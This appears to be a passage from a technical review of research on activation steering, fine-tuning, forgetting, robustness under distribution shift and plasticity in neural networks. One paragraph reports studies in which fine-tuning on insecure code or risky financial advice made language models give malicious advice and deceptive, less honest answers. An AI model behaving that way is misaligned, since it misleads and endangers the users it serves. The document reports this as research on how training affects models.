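| Method | Non-Chinese tokens, Wikipedia | Non-Chinese tokens, other web text |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed strength, not tuned | 17.2% | 18.7% |
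| Fixed strength, tuned | 11.2% | 8.2% |
| Adaptive strength | 10.6% | 6.6% |
| Best possible strength for each input | 4.4% | 3.9% |

The adaptive method produced 19% fewer non-Chinese tokens than the tuned fixed strength on other web text, but only about 6% fewer on Wikipedia. A tuned strength is fitted to one kind of text, so it makes sense that adapting to each input helps more under a distribution shift. The method still closed only about a third of the gap to the best possible result on web text, and less than a tenth on Wikipedia.

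The experiment shows that following the model's geometry can make steering more effective, as measured by whether the next token was Chinese. It did not test whether the model wrote good Chinese or kept its other abilities, so we can't conclude that this method degrades the model less.

### Whether the two explanations fit together

The two explanations are compatible if layers correct errors only over a limited distance. The layers would then undo a weak push. A moderate push in the right direction would move the activation into another natural basin, where the output changes but stays coherent. A very strong push would leave the activation too far from any basin for the layers to correct, and the text would degrade. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim themselves note that activation plateaus could reflect a mechanism that returns slightly abnormal activations to the manifold.

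Xu and colleagues found that preference rises steadily from zero as steering strength increases. This appears to conflict with the idea of basins with barriers, which suggests that a small push should do almost nothing. One possible reason is that their curves average over many questions. If each activation lies at a different distance from its barrier, each increase in strength moves a few more across, and the average rises smoothly even if each individual change is abrupt. Correction may also be only partial, as Patrawala and colleagues' results suggest, so that even a small push has some effect. Plotting each question's curve separately would help show which explanation is right.

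A more direct test would be to steer a model at many strengths and measure how abnormal its activations are at each later layer. If the combined account is correct, the activations should become more normal from layer to layer after weak steering but not after very strong steering, and utility should start to fall at about the strength where this correction fails. Luo and colleagues suggest that their diffusion model could detect unusual activations, so it might provide the measurement.

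If this account is right, the same mechanism protects a model from small disturbances and makes it resist weak steering. It resembles the feedback controller described earlier, which made a system more stable but also harder to move. Users who respond by increasing the steering strength may cause the damage seen in benchmark tests. Steering towards a natural basin, or along the manifold, might achieve the same effect with less damage.

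An experiment with a different architecture supports this idea. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) describes a model whose later layers keep only the strongest components of a coded version of the activations, so they can discard stray components that steering introduces. The model's highest concept score under steering was about 0.23, compared with 0.18 for an ordinary model, and its fluency fell more slowly as steering strength increased. This correction seems to have made the model easier to control, presumably because it removed the side effects of steering but kept the intended change.

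### Recovery in the middle of an answer

Steered models sometimes recover visibly. In experiments by McKenzie and colleagues, a steered Llama-3.3-70B restarted some of its off-topic answers. To test whether the model was detecting the steering itself, they gave its off-topic openings to an unsteered copy as the start of the copy's own answers. The unsteered copy restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of its restarts improved the answer. In a matched comparison, the steered model restarted in 2% to 3% of cases, and about half of its restarts improved the answer.

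Off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, even if the model doesn't detect the disturbance inside its network. Steering makes restarts rarer and less successful, so it makes the model worse at correcting its own mistakes. Ordinary ability tests could easily miss this loss of robustness.

The improvement after a restart is harder to explain, because the steering continues. McKenzie and colleagues scored the relevance of the steered model's text in three situations. The average was 8.7 with no earlier text, 30.4 after an on-topic passage from an unsteered model, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. Having on-topic text to continue accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest might come from the wording of the correction or from some internal mechanism.

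There is some evidence that features inside the model contribute to recovery. Switching off 26 features associated with self-correction reduced successful recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8% of answers, while switching off random features caused no reduction. Recovery was most common at intermediate steering strengths, since stronger steering made the text repetitive.

McKenzie and colleagues did not see this result in the four smaller models they tested, all of which recovered in less than 1% of cases. These models differed from the largest one in architecture and training as well as size, so the reason is unclear. Telling the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed it was going off topic raised successful recoveries in Llama-3.3-70B to 14.8%. Fine-tuning the 8B Llama model on examples of self-correction was less useful. The model restarted more often, but each restart was no more likely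 to improve the answer.

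## Experiments on fine-tuning and performance under new conditions

Unlike steering, fine-tuning leaves lasting changes in the weights. Researchers first studied how these changes affect robustness in image classifiers, because it is easy to train a classifier on one kind of picture and test it on another. Recent experiments on language models have also measured forgetting. Many of these studies found large losses, but several also found a way to teach the model the same task with much smaller losses.

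### Training a whole network or only its last layer

The earlier layers of an image classifier turn a picture into a list of features, and the last layer turns those features into an answer such as "bear". To use a pretrained classifier for a new task, a developer usually replaces the last layer with one that has random weights. The developer can then train only this layer (linear probing) or the whole network.

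In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) compared these methods on ten distribution shifts. In one, they trained the network on sketches and tested it on photographs, clip art and paintings of the same things. In another, they trained it on satellite images of North America and tested it on images of Africa and Europe.

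| What they trained | Average accuracy, in-distribution | Average accuracy, out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Whole network | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Last layer first, then whole network | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Training the whole network scored 2 points higher than linear probing on familiar pictures but 7 points lower on unfamiliar ones. It did worse on eight of the ten shifted test sets, and the makers of the other two had tried to copy the original test set closely. The gap was largest for the network trained on sketches, which scored 56% on other kinds of picture, compared with 80% for linear probing.

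These 7 points are the difference between two training methods. They don't measure a drop from the model's earlier performance, because a network with a random last layer can't do the task until it is trained.

### Feature distortion

Kumar and colleagues explain the loss by feature distortion, which a model with three weights can illustrate:

prediction = v × (b₁x₁ + b₂x₂)

Here b₁ and b₂ stand for the feature extractor and v for the last layer. The right answer is always x₁ + x₂. The pretrained features are correct, with b₁ = b₂ = 1, but the new last layer starts at v = 0.2. In the training data, x₂ is always zero.

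For an example with x₁ = 1, the error is e = 1 − v·b₁. If the training steps are very small, the weights change at rates proportional to

v: e × b₁  b₁: e × v  b₂: 0

The weight b₂ stays at 1 because the training data always multiply it by zero. The other two rates imply that v² and b₁² grow by equal amounts. They start at 0.04 and 1, and training stops when v·b₁ = 1, which happens at v² = 0.63 and b₁² = 1.59. The final weights are v = 0.79, b₁ = 1.26 and b₂ = 1.

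The model now fits the training data perfectly. But when x₂ is 1 and x₁ is 0, it predicts 0.79, which is 21% too low. If the developer had trained only v, v would have risen to 1 and the model would have been correct on both inputs. Training the whole network split the correction between v and b₁, so the features no longer had the right proportions.

Kumar and colleagues proved a general version of this for two-layer linear networks. If the pretrained features are perfect and the new data vary in directions the training data never covered, fine-tuning from a random last layer leaves some error on the new data at every point in training, so stopping early doesn't remove it. Their image experiments were consistent with this: whole-network training averaged 61% accuracy and linear probing 67%, even when they used the shifted test data to decide when to stop.

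The mathematical analysis also led to a remedy, which is to train the last layer first and then the whole network. In the example, v is already 1 when whole-network training begins, so the error is zero and nothing changes. If v starts at 0.9 instead, the final error on x₂ is about 5%. In the experiments, this two-stage method had the best average accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar pictures, and it used about as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning. The usual method therefore caused the 7-point loss, which was not a necessary consequence of higher accuracy.

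Real networks match the theory only roughly. On a set of animal pictures, whole-network training moved the features of familiar images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of unfamiliar images by 0.0167, whereas in the linear example the features for the unfamiliar input do not move at all. Two-stage training moved both kinds of features about 20 times less than whole-network training did, which is stronger evidence for the theory.

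The theory also depends on good pretrained features. Suppose pretraining had wrongly set b₂ to 1.5. Training v alone would then overpredict x₂ by 50%, while training all the weights would overpredict it by only 19%, because the two errors partly cancel. Kumar and colleagues found that training all the weights could do better under a shift when the features came from an older, weaker pretraining method.

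*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared seven fine-tuning methods on six training domains and found the opposite ranking from Kumar and colleagues. Under natural shifts, full fine-tuning had the highest accuracy, at 73%, and linear probing had the lowest, at 61%. Weaker features or milder shifts might explain the difference. The paper did find a tradeoff between accuracy and robustness to adversarial inputs, so a method can be robust to one kind of disturbance but not another.

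### Effective robustness

Classifiers that do better on ordinary pictures usually do better on shifted ones too. A fair comparison should allow for this, so researchers use a measure called effective robustness:

effective robustness = accuracy under the shift − accuracy expected from the trend

The trend comes from many existing models. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, fitted it for ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, and ImageNetV2, a newer test set that other researchers built by the same procedure. With logit(p) = ln[p/(1 − p)], their trend is

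logit(expected accuracy) = 0.92 × logit(ImageNet accuracy) − 0.49

A classifier that scores 75% on ImageNet should therefore score about 63% on ImageNetV2, and one that scores 85% should score about 75%. If a model scores 75% on ImageNet and 66% on ImageNetV2, its effective robustness is 3 points, because it scores 3 points above the expected 63%. If more training raises its scores to 85% and 75%, its effective robustness falls to zero, even though its accuracy on ImageNetV2 has risen by 9 points.

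Andreassen and colleagues found that as they fine-tuned pretrained classifiers, effective robustness rose, peaked midway through training and then declined, even though accuracy on both test sets kept improving. By the end of training, the effective robustness was gone on ImageNetV2, but some remained on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R, which change the viewpoint or style of the pictures. Networks trained from random weights never showed much effective robustness.

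The lost advantage was real, since the best model at its peak of effective robustness correctly classified 10% of the ImageNet test images that every standard model had misclassified. Those images made up 4.8% of the test set.

Feature distortion cannot fully explain the decline in effective robustness, which also occurred when Andreassen and colleagues trained only the last layer, leaving the features unchanged. Forgetting doesn't explain it either. When they fine-tuned an ImageNet model on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39%. Mixing ImageNet pictures into the training kept that accuracy at 63%, but the model lost just as much effective robustness.

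For someone choosing between the half-trained and the fully trained model, the fully trained one is usually better despite this decline, because it is more accurate under the shift. The decline matters more to researchers, because it suggests that a model could combine the high accuracy that comes from fine-tuning with the advantage that pretraining gave it. None of the methods Andreassen and colleagues tried achieved this.

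### Averaging old and new weights

Wortsman and colleagues proposed a simple way to keep some of the pretrained model's robustness. Their method, WiSE-FT, averages the weights from before and after fine-tuning:

final weights = (1 − α) × original weights + α × fine-tuned weights

This is the same as scaling the weight change by α in the formula that covers both steering and fine-tuning. In the three-weight example, if the model with v = 1 is the original, averaging it equally with the distorted model gives a model that underpredicts x₂ by 10% instead of 21% and overpredicts x₁ by only 1%.

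Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness After Fine-Tuning*, tested this method and several others on eight variants of ImageNet, including sketches, cartoons and corrupted photographs. They fine-tuned a model on one variant, measured how its accuracy changed on the other seven, and repeated this for every variant. The table shows the average change in percentage points for networks with the same design but different pretraining data.

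| Fine-tuning method | ImageNet (about 1 million images) | ImageNet-21K (14 million) | LAION-2B (2 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | +1.3 | −5.5 | −38.1 |
| Last layer first, then whole network | +2.3 | −2.6 | −37.1 |
| Penalty for changing important weights | +2.8 | +0.6 | −12.5 |
| LoRA | +0.9 | −2.1 | −3.6 |
| Last layer only | +0.7 | −0.3 | −2.0 |
| WiSE-FT | +3.6 | +1.7 | −21.6 |
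| Average of four models | +3.9 | +2.2 | −17.9 |

The four averaged models were the original, an ordinary fine-tuned copy and two copies trained with methods meant to limit forgetting. Averaging them improved overall robustness for the networks with less pretraining data, so fine-tuning doesn't always reduce robustness. The network pretrained on LAION-2B was the most robust at the start, but after ordinary fine-tuning it did worse than the one pretrained only on ImageNet.

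Two-stage training, which had removed the trade-off in Kumar and colleagues' experiments, barely helped the LAION-2B network. Feature distortion may not be the main problem, because every network in the table already had a last layer trained on ImageNet. Hwang and colleagues also ruled out some simpler explanations, since the loss appeared early in training, persisted with a much smaller learning rate, and occurred even when the fine-tuning pictures were ordinary photographs. Small fine-tuning sets made the loss much worse, but Hwang and colleagues could not identify the mechanism.

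Linear probing and LoRA, the methods that protected the LAION-2B network best, leave the original weights frozen. Linear probing also tends to learn the new task less well, which partly explains why it protects the network. Ordinary fine-tuning of the ImageNet network changed its robustness by between −4.0 and +5.9 points, depending on which variant of the data was used. The largest gain came from a variant with many kinds of corruption, which probably prepared the network for other altered images.

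### Forgetting and distance from the original model

Language models have many abilities that a developer may not think to test after fine-tuning. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared how much supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning make a model forget. They trained a 3B instruction-tuned Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or using software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. In reinforcement learning, the reward depended only on whether the answer or action succeeded. To measure forgetting, they tested the language model on six unrelated benchmarks and the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

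They trained dozens of models with different settings, using reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning, and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning the new task and keeping old abilities. Reinforcement learning improved the new ability while hardly changing the old ones, whereas improvement with supervised fine-tuning came with substantial forgetting, especially in mathematics.

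Shenfeld and colleagues traced the difference to how far training moved the model's answers from the original ones. They measured this distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence on questions from the new task:

KL = Σ P₀(y) × ln[P₀(y) / P(y)]

The sum is over the possible answers y, where P₀ is the probability of each answer in the original model and P is its probability in the tuned model. In a hypothetical example, a question has two correct answers, A and B, and one wrong answer, C.

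| Model | A | B | C | KL from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Tuned by reweighting its own correct answers | 74% | 25% | 1% | 0.43 |
| Tuned on examples that always give A | 98% | 1% | 1% | 0.90 |
| Tuned on examples that always give B | 1% | 98% | 1% | 2.74 |

All three tuned models are right 99% of the time, but some moved much further from the original than others. Reinforcement learning changes how likely the model is to give each of its own answers, while supervised fine-tuning shifts the model towards whatever answers the training examples contain. Shenfeld and colleagues proved, for a simplified set of models and a pass-or-fail reward, that a standard form of reinforcement learning ends at the fully successful model closest to the original.

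To test whether distance controls forgetting, they trained a small network to tell even digits from odd ones, accepting any even digit as a correct label for an even number. The network had also learned to recognise clothing, and they measured how much of that ability it lost. Distance from the original network accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while the size of the weight changes accounted for at most 58%. In the language models, distance accounted for 71%, and they attribute the looser relation to measurement noise.

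A further experiment with the small network is stronger evidence than these correlations. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which correct labels were closest to the network's original answers, and supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the answers of a reinforcement-trained network also matched reinforcement learning, so the choice of target answers mattered more than the type of training.

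Shenfeld and colleagues also checked whether the advantage of reinforcement learning came from learning from mistakes, since it makes wrong answers less likely as well as right ones more likely. Training only on correct answers sampled from the model still changed it little. Training on both right and wrong answers from outside sources changed it about as much as supervised fine-tuning did. The benefit therefore came from training on the model's own answers. They could not explain why moving further from the original model on a new task damages old abilities, and they did not test the largest models.

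### Replay and a penalty on distance

If distance from the original model causes forgetting, a developer can penalise that distance directly during supervised fine-tuning. Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, added β times a KL divergence to the training loss, where β sets the strength of the penalty. They combined this with replay, which mixes old material into the new training data. They used ordinary web text as a substitute for the original pretraining data, which companies rarely publish.

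The experiments used LoRA to train instruction-tuned Qwen models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights on small tasks, such as simplifying text and writing headlines, with 1,000 training examples each. Forgetting is the average drop on the six benchmarks Shenfeld and colleagues used, and new-task gain is the increase in similarity to reference answers.

| Web texts per training example | β | Forgetting | New-task gain |
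|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 0.001 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0 | 4.6 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 0.01 | −0.1 | 1.7 |

Without protection against forgetting, the models lost 15 points of general ability and gained only a little on the new task, even though LoRA trained fewer than 0.5% as many weights as the model contained. Adding replay and a weak penalty cut forgetting by a factor of more than seven, and the models learned the task at least as well, so most of the loss was avoidable. A penalty strong enough to remove forgetting completely also reduced what the models learned, so some trade-off remained.

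Larger models forgot more. The loss grew from 9.3 points in the smallest model to 20.9 in the largest, which ended up scoring slightly below the 1.5B model without fine-tuning. This conflicts with some earlier findings that larger models forget less. Riemer and colleagues chose the main training settings from trials on the 3B model, so those settings may have been less suitable for larger ones. The result also counts against the idea, suggested by highly optimized tolerance, that tuning harms other abilities because capacity is scarce. The 14B model had enough capacity for both the new task and its old abilities, since it kept nearly all of them when the training included replay and a penalty.

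A model that scores lower on these benchmarks after fine-tuning may not always have lost knowledge. Two of the six test whether a model follows formatting instructions and whether it writes working code. A model that has just learned to write headlines might fail them by answering in the wrong form.

### New rules and new pictures

A model can also keep its old abilities and still fail on a slightly different version of the new task. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested this with an 11B Llama model that accepts text and images. In a card game, the model had to combine the values of four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model trained with compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right". The prompt stated the rule each time.

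Chu and colleagues also changed the images. In one task, they trained on black cards and tested on red ones. In another, they trained on routes in New York and tested on routes in other cities. Both kinds of training started from the same model and used equal computation.

| Change at test time | Before | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
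| Card values, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Directions, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Directions, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Card colour | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| City | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

Under every shift, reinforcement learning improved performance and supervised fine-tuning reduced it. Performance in text navigation fell from 81% to 1% after supervised fine-tuning, probably because the model had learned to answer with compass directions whatever the prompt asked for, rather than because it had lost spatial knowledge. Every training example used compass directions, so the model never had to read the rule that called for them.

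The contrast between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning is less clear-cut than the paper's title suggests. Reinforcement learning worked only after some supervised fine-tuning, because the base model's answers were too long and disorganised to score. When Chu and colleagues started from a model with too much supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning could not restore its performance under the new rule. The model also received feedback from a checking program and could revise its answers. In the text card game, training with up to ten attempts per problem improved results under the new rule by 6 points, compared with 0.5 points for training with one attempt.

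Better supervised data may close some of the generalisation gap between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) attributes much of the gap to the training data and proposes filtering the supervised examples. It also cites earlier work in which relatively small models reasoned better after imitating a stronger model than after reinforcement learning.

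Reinforcement learning can instead make a model's answers less varied. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, found that RLHF produced less varied answers than supervised fine-tuning, although it generalised better to new inputs, particularly under larger shifts. The loss of variety seems to conflict with Shenfeld and colleagues' theorem, in which reweighting keeps the proportions between correct answers. The difference probably comes from the reward. A pass-or-fail reward gives A and B in the earlier table the same score, but a reward model may score A slightly higher, and training then favours shifting nearly all the probability to A.

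### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuned models can also carry over too much of what they learned, unlike the models in Chu and colleagues' supervised experiments, which carried over too little. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to write code with security flaws without telling the user. Some of the models then gave malicious advice and deceptive answers to questions unrelated to programming. Similarly, the Llama model that Herbster and colleagues repaired by steering had become less honest after fine-tuning on risky financial advice.

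The models could still write fluent and relevant answers, so this is not ordinary forgetting. For comparison, Betley and colleagues used training examples in which users asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The answers contained the same kind of flawed code, but training on them did not produce the broad change in behaviour. The models seem to have learned something about the intention behind the answers as well as how to write them. A developer therefore cannot predict the effects of fine-tuning from the task alone.

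### Aim, data, method or distance

The aim of fine-tuning doesn't by itself determine how much performance a model loses elsewhere, because the loss varies widely for the same aim. Shenfeld and colleagues' models reached the same accuracy on the new task with very different amounts of forgetting, and Riemer and colleagues' models learned to write headlines with or without a large loss. Some aims may still require a loss. If a developer wants a model to use compass directions even when the prompt asks for left and right, a model that does so will fail Chu and colleagues' test.

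Distance from the original model is a good predictor of forgetting, but it can't be a complete measure of robustness. A model that has not changed forgets nothing, yet Chu and colleagues' starting model scored only 17% in new cities and had to change to reach 78%. Distance on the new task also doesn't measure the direction of the change. Two training sets could move a model equally far on programming questions but affect its honesty very differently.

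The effects of the data and the method are hard to separate, because reinforcement learning produces its own training data. Shenfeld and colleagues' experiment with the closest correct labels suggests that the data matter more, at least for forgetting. To test this for performance under new conditions, researchers could train copies of one model on Chu and colleagues' card game, some on examples with one rule and others on examples with several. They would adjust the training so that every copy ended at the same distance from the original. If the copies trained on several rules still did better under an unfamiliar one, that would show that varied data help regardless of how far training moves the model.

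## Experiments on whether trained models can still learn and adapt

A model can lose old skills without losing plasticity, the ability to learn new ones, and the reverse can also happen. Suppose two copies of a model trained on French are then trained on German. The first learns German in 1,000 training steps but loses most of its French. The second keeps all of its French but is less plastic, because it needs 3,000 steps to learn German.

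Researchers measure plasticity by training a model on a long sequence of tasks. They can record how well the model learns each task, but this works only if the tasks are equally hard. If the model does badly on the fiftieth task, it may have become worse at learning, or the task may just be harder. Alternatively, they can pause from time to time and train a copy of the model on the same unfamiliar task each time.

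The standard demonstration of lost plasticity is *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, which Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues summarise some of its experiments on tasks built from a collection of handwritten digits. Networks tended to lose plasticity after long training on changing data, and smaller networks lost it sooner. As a remedy, Dohare and colleagues proposed periodically giving new starting weights to units that are rarely active. These units contribute little to the output, and training barely changes their outgoing weights because each adjustment is proportional to the unit's activity.

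### Language models that rotate through eight languages

Those networks were small and the tasks artificial, so Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues looked for the same loss in language models trained on real text. They rotated through eight languages and tested copies of each model on Vietnamese. The models trained on each language for 5 billion tokens at a time, so a full cycle took 40 billion, and the longest runs lasted 48 cycles. The models had between 5 million and 314 million weights, not counting the table that turns tokens into numbers. Training programs keep running averages of past adjustments, and the researchers reset these before every task so that outdated averages could not explain a decline.

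The larger models at first became better at learning Vietnamese, presumably because other languages had taught them something useful. The area under the loss curve fell by 0.5% in the 53-million-weight model and by more than 1.5% in the largest one. In every model, however, the area eventually began to rise. The rise started right after the first cycle in the two smallest models, but only after the seventh in a model with 83 million weights. The researchers fitted a formula to the starting points:

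T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

Here P is the number of weights and T is the number of 5-billion-token language visits before the decline begins. A model with ten times as many weights can train about 6.7 times as long before it starts to lose plasticity. The formula gives 360 visits, or 1.8 trillion tokens, for a model with 1 billion weights, and about 9 trillion tokens for one with 7 billion.

In these experiments, greater size delayed the loss but did not prevent it. The formula is much less certain for large models, because a model with 7 billion weights is more than 20 times the size of the largest one tested, and two of the tested models lie well off the fitted line. The effect was also small. Models learned Vietnamese better just after seeing English than just after seeing Japanese, and these differences often hid the decline. The experiment shows when learning starts to slow, but it gives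 no reason to think that large models become unable to learn.

To test whether sudden changes of language caused the loss of plasticity, the researchers trained their three smallest models on a constant mixture of all eight languages. All three still lost plasticity. The 27-million-weight model took 475 billion tokens of mixed text to become worse at learning Vietnamese than it had been at its first test, compared with 320 billion tokens when the languages were rotated. Changing tasks may therefore speed up the loss, but it isn't necessary for it. The models lost plasticity even though nobody was pushing them towards any particular behaviour, which matters for the question of control.

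### Changes inside the declining networks

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also looked for internal changes that might explain the decline. They measured the average size of the weights, which other researchers had linked to lost plasticity, and counted inactive units, those with less than 1% of their layer's average activity. They also examined attention heads, the parts of a language model that determine how much each earlier token counts. A "collapsed" head attends to very few tokens, while a "lazy" head spreads its attention almost evenly over all of them.

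In the 53-million-weight model, more than 95% of the units in one layer became inactive. In the 106-million-weight model, nearly 80% of the units in one layer became inactive, and all the attention heads in one layer became lazy.

None of the changes matched the decline in every model, though. The 106-million-weight model began to lose plasticity at the eighth cycle, but its weights shrank on average from then until the twentieth. The 53-million-weight model got better at learning Vietnamese over the first seven cycles while its weights were growing. The 12-million-weight model kept getting worse after the fifth cycle without a rise in inactive units. Collapsed attention heads became more common in one model and rarer in another. The measurements also show only correlations, since the researchers did not revive the inactive units or repair the collapsed heads to see whether learning recovered.

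### Longer pretraining makes weights more fragile

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found a related problem in OLMo-1B, a model with 1 billion weights. They took published checkpoints from different points in its pretraining and trained each one to follow instructions. The checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens performed better than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion before this fine-tuning, but worse after it. It scored up to 3% lower on a test of instruction-following and about 2% lower on science questions, roughly the level of a checkpoint pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

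These checkpoints came from a single training run in which the learning rate fell over time, so the later ones differed in more than the amount of text. To avoid this, Springer and colleagues pretrained their own models, with 15 to 90 million weights, on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise damaged its predictions of ordinary text. Because the noise was not directed at any task, this experiment shows that long pretraining alone can make a network less robust to changes in its weights.

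A simplified linear network shows how this can happen. It learns one feature at a time, starting with the strongest. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ², but the feature can also be disturbed by noise. In a network with d inputs and noise of size γ, the loss after adding noise changes by

change in loss ≥ (2dγ² − σ) × σ

If 2dγ² is 0.5, a strong feature with σ = 2 lowers the loss by 4 and adds about 1 to the damage from noise, so learning it improves even the disturbed network. A weak feature with σ = 0.2 lowers the loss by only 0.04 and adds about 0.1 to the damage. Late in pretraining, only weak features are left to learn, so each one improves the intact network slightly but makes the disturbed network worse.

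Like noise, fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate did more damage after longer pretraining. The results were more mixed when Springer and colleagues chose the best learning rate for each model. Very long pretraining eventually reduced performance on the new task in two of six small tasks and worsened prediction of ordinary text in four. Much of the problem is therefore forgetting, though the models also lost some ability to learn. Smaller adjustments during fine-tuning protected the old abilities, but the models sometimes learned the new task less well.

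They found no such problem in a model with 7 billion weights pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. This is consistent with the formula from the language-rotation experiment, under which the decline at that size would start near 9 trillion tokens. Meta pretrained Llama-3-8B on 15 trillion tokens, which would be past that point, but the formula is too uncertain at this scale to establish that the model lost anything.

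### A worse base model can be a better starting point

Developers can influence plasticity through ordinary settings of pretraining. One of these is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step:

new weight = weight after the usual adjustment − (learning rate × λ × old weight)

Weight decay shrinks each weight by 0.004% per training step when the learning rate is 0.0004 and the decay coefficient λ has its usual value of 0.1. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models that differed only in λ, then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks, including six that required step-by-step reasoning.

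| Model | Pretraining tokens per weight | λ with the lowest pretraining loss | λ with the best reasoning after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5B | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1B | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4B | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1B | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1B | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In four of the five rows, the best λ for the fine-tuned model was higher than the best λ for the base model. The clearest case is the OLMo-2 model with longer pretraining. Raising λ from 0.1 to 1.0 increased its pretraining loss from 2.61 to 2.71 and lowered its average accuracy on five general tests from 61% to 56%, but the model with λ = 1.0 did noticeably better at the reasoning tasks after fine-tuning. The best results came from λ = 0.3, which lowered the base model's accuracy by only about 1 point.

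Because the models in each group differed only in λ, the experiment shows that weight decay caused the improvement. But the improvement may not have been in plasticity itself, because Han and colleagues measured the final score on each new task, which depends on what a model already knows as well as how well it learns. They also found that simple classifiers could identify the topic or mood of a text more accurately from the activations of models with higher weight decay. Those models may therefore have started with more usable features, which would help them even if they learned no faster.

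Some of the models that learned the new tasks best also lost more of their earlier accuracy. Han and colleagues caution that for very large models with very long pretraining, a lower pretraining loss might be worth more than extra plasticity.

### Learning a second task after reinforcement learning

The experiments so far vary pretraining. In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) tested whether post-training for one task makes the next task harder to learn. They compared ordinary reinforcement learning with their own method, Fast-Slow Training, which improves the prompt and the weights together. Every six training steps, the GEPA optimiser tests prompts on the current model, and another language model, GPT-5.2, reads the failed attempts and suggests changes. Reinforcement learning then continues with the four or eight best prompts. These prompts grow into long lists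 of warnings, such as not to invent numbers when predicting a program's output.

The main test of plasticity used models with 8 billion weights, first trained on mathematics or physics with either Fast-Slow Training or ordinary reinforcement learning. All the models then received the same ordinary reinforcement learning on HoVer-hard, where the model writes a search query to find the Wikipedia articles needed to check a claim. After physics, the models trained by Fast-Slow Training reached 24.2% and those trained by ordinary reinforcement learning reached 19.9%. After mathematics, the model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning fell to about 0% within 40 steps and stayed there for the rest of the 400-step run, while the Fast-Slow model learned almost as well as a model with no earlier task training.

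The 0% score is only 2.6 percentage points below the original Qwen3-8B model's score on HoVer-hard. The more important result is that the model did not improve, which could happen without any damage to its ability to adjust its weights. The form of reinforcement learning used here compares eight attempts at the same problem, and if all eight earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that problem, so a model that never succeeds gets stuck. In another experiment by Tiwari and colleagues, a model with no earlier task training stayed near zero for about 250 steps on a difficult path-finding puzzle before it began to improve. Training the stuck HoVer model on examples of good search queries would show whether it could still learn when given a usable signal.

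Tiwari and colleagues attribute the preserved plasticity partly to smaller drift from the base model. For equal scores on the training task, Fast-Slow Training produced up to 70% less drift, measured by KL divergence. But in mathematics the two methods drifted equally far for equal scores, so lower drift can't easily explain the largest difference in plasticity, which appeared in an experiment whose first task was mathematics.

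A test with three tasks in a row also counts against drift as the main explanation. Tiwari and colleagues trained the model for 200 steps each on HoVer (a version of the search task), CodeIO (predicting a program's output) and physics. They added several variants of reinforcement learning for comparison.

| Method | CodeIO accuracy at the end |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 20.4% |
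| With 20% of each batch from earlier tasks | 19.1% |
| With a penalty on drift from the base model | 20.2% |
| With one round of prompt optimisation per task | 34.2% |
| Fast-Slow Training | 40.6% |

Every method kept its HoVer accuracy between 44% and 46%, so the models forgot similar amounts of HoVer and differed mainly in what they could learn. Neither replaying old tasks nor penalising drift helped, although Tiwari and colleagues tried only one penalty, and it was fairly weak. Optimising the prompt once per task recovered most of the difference.

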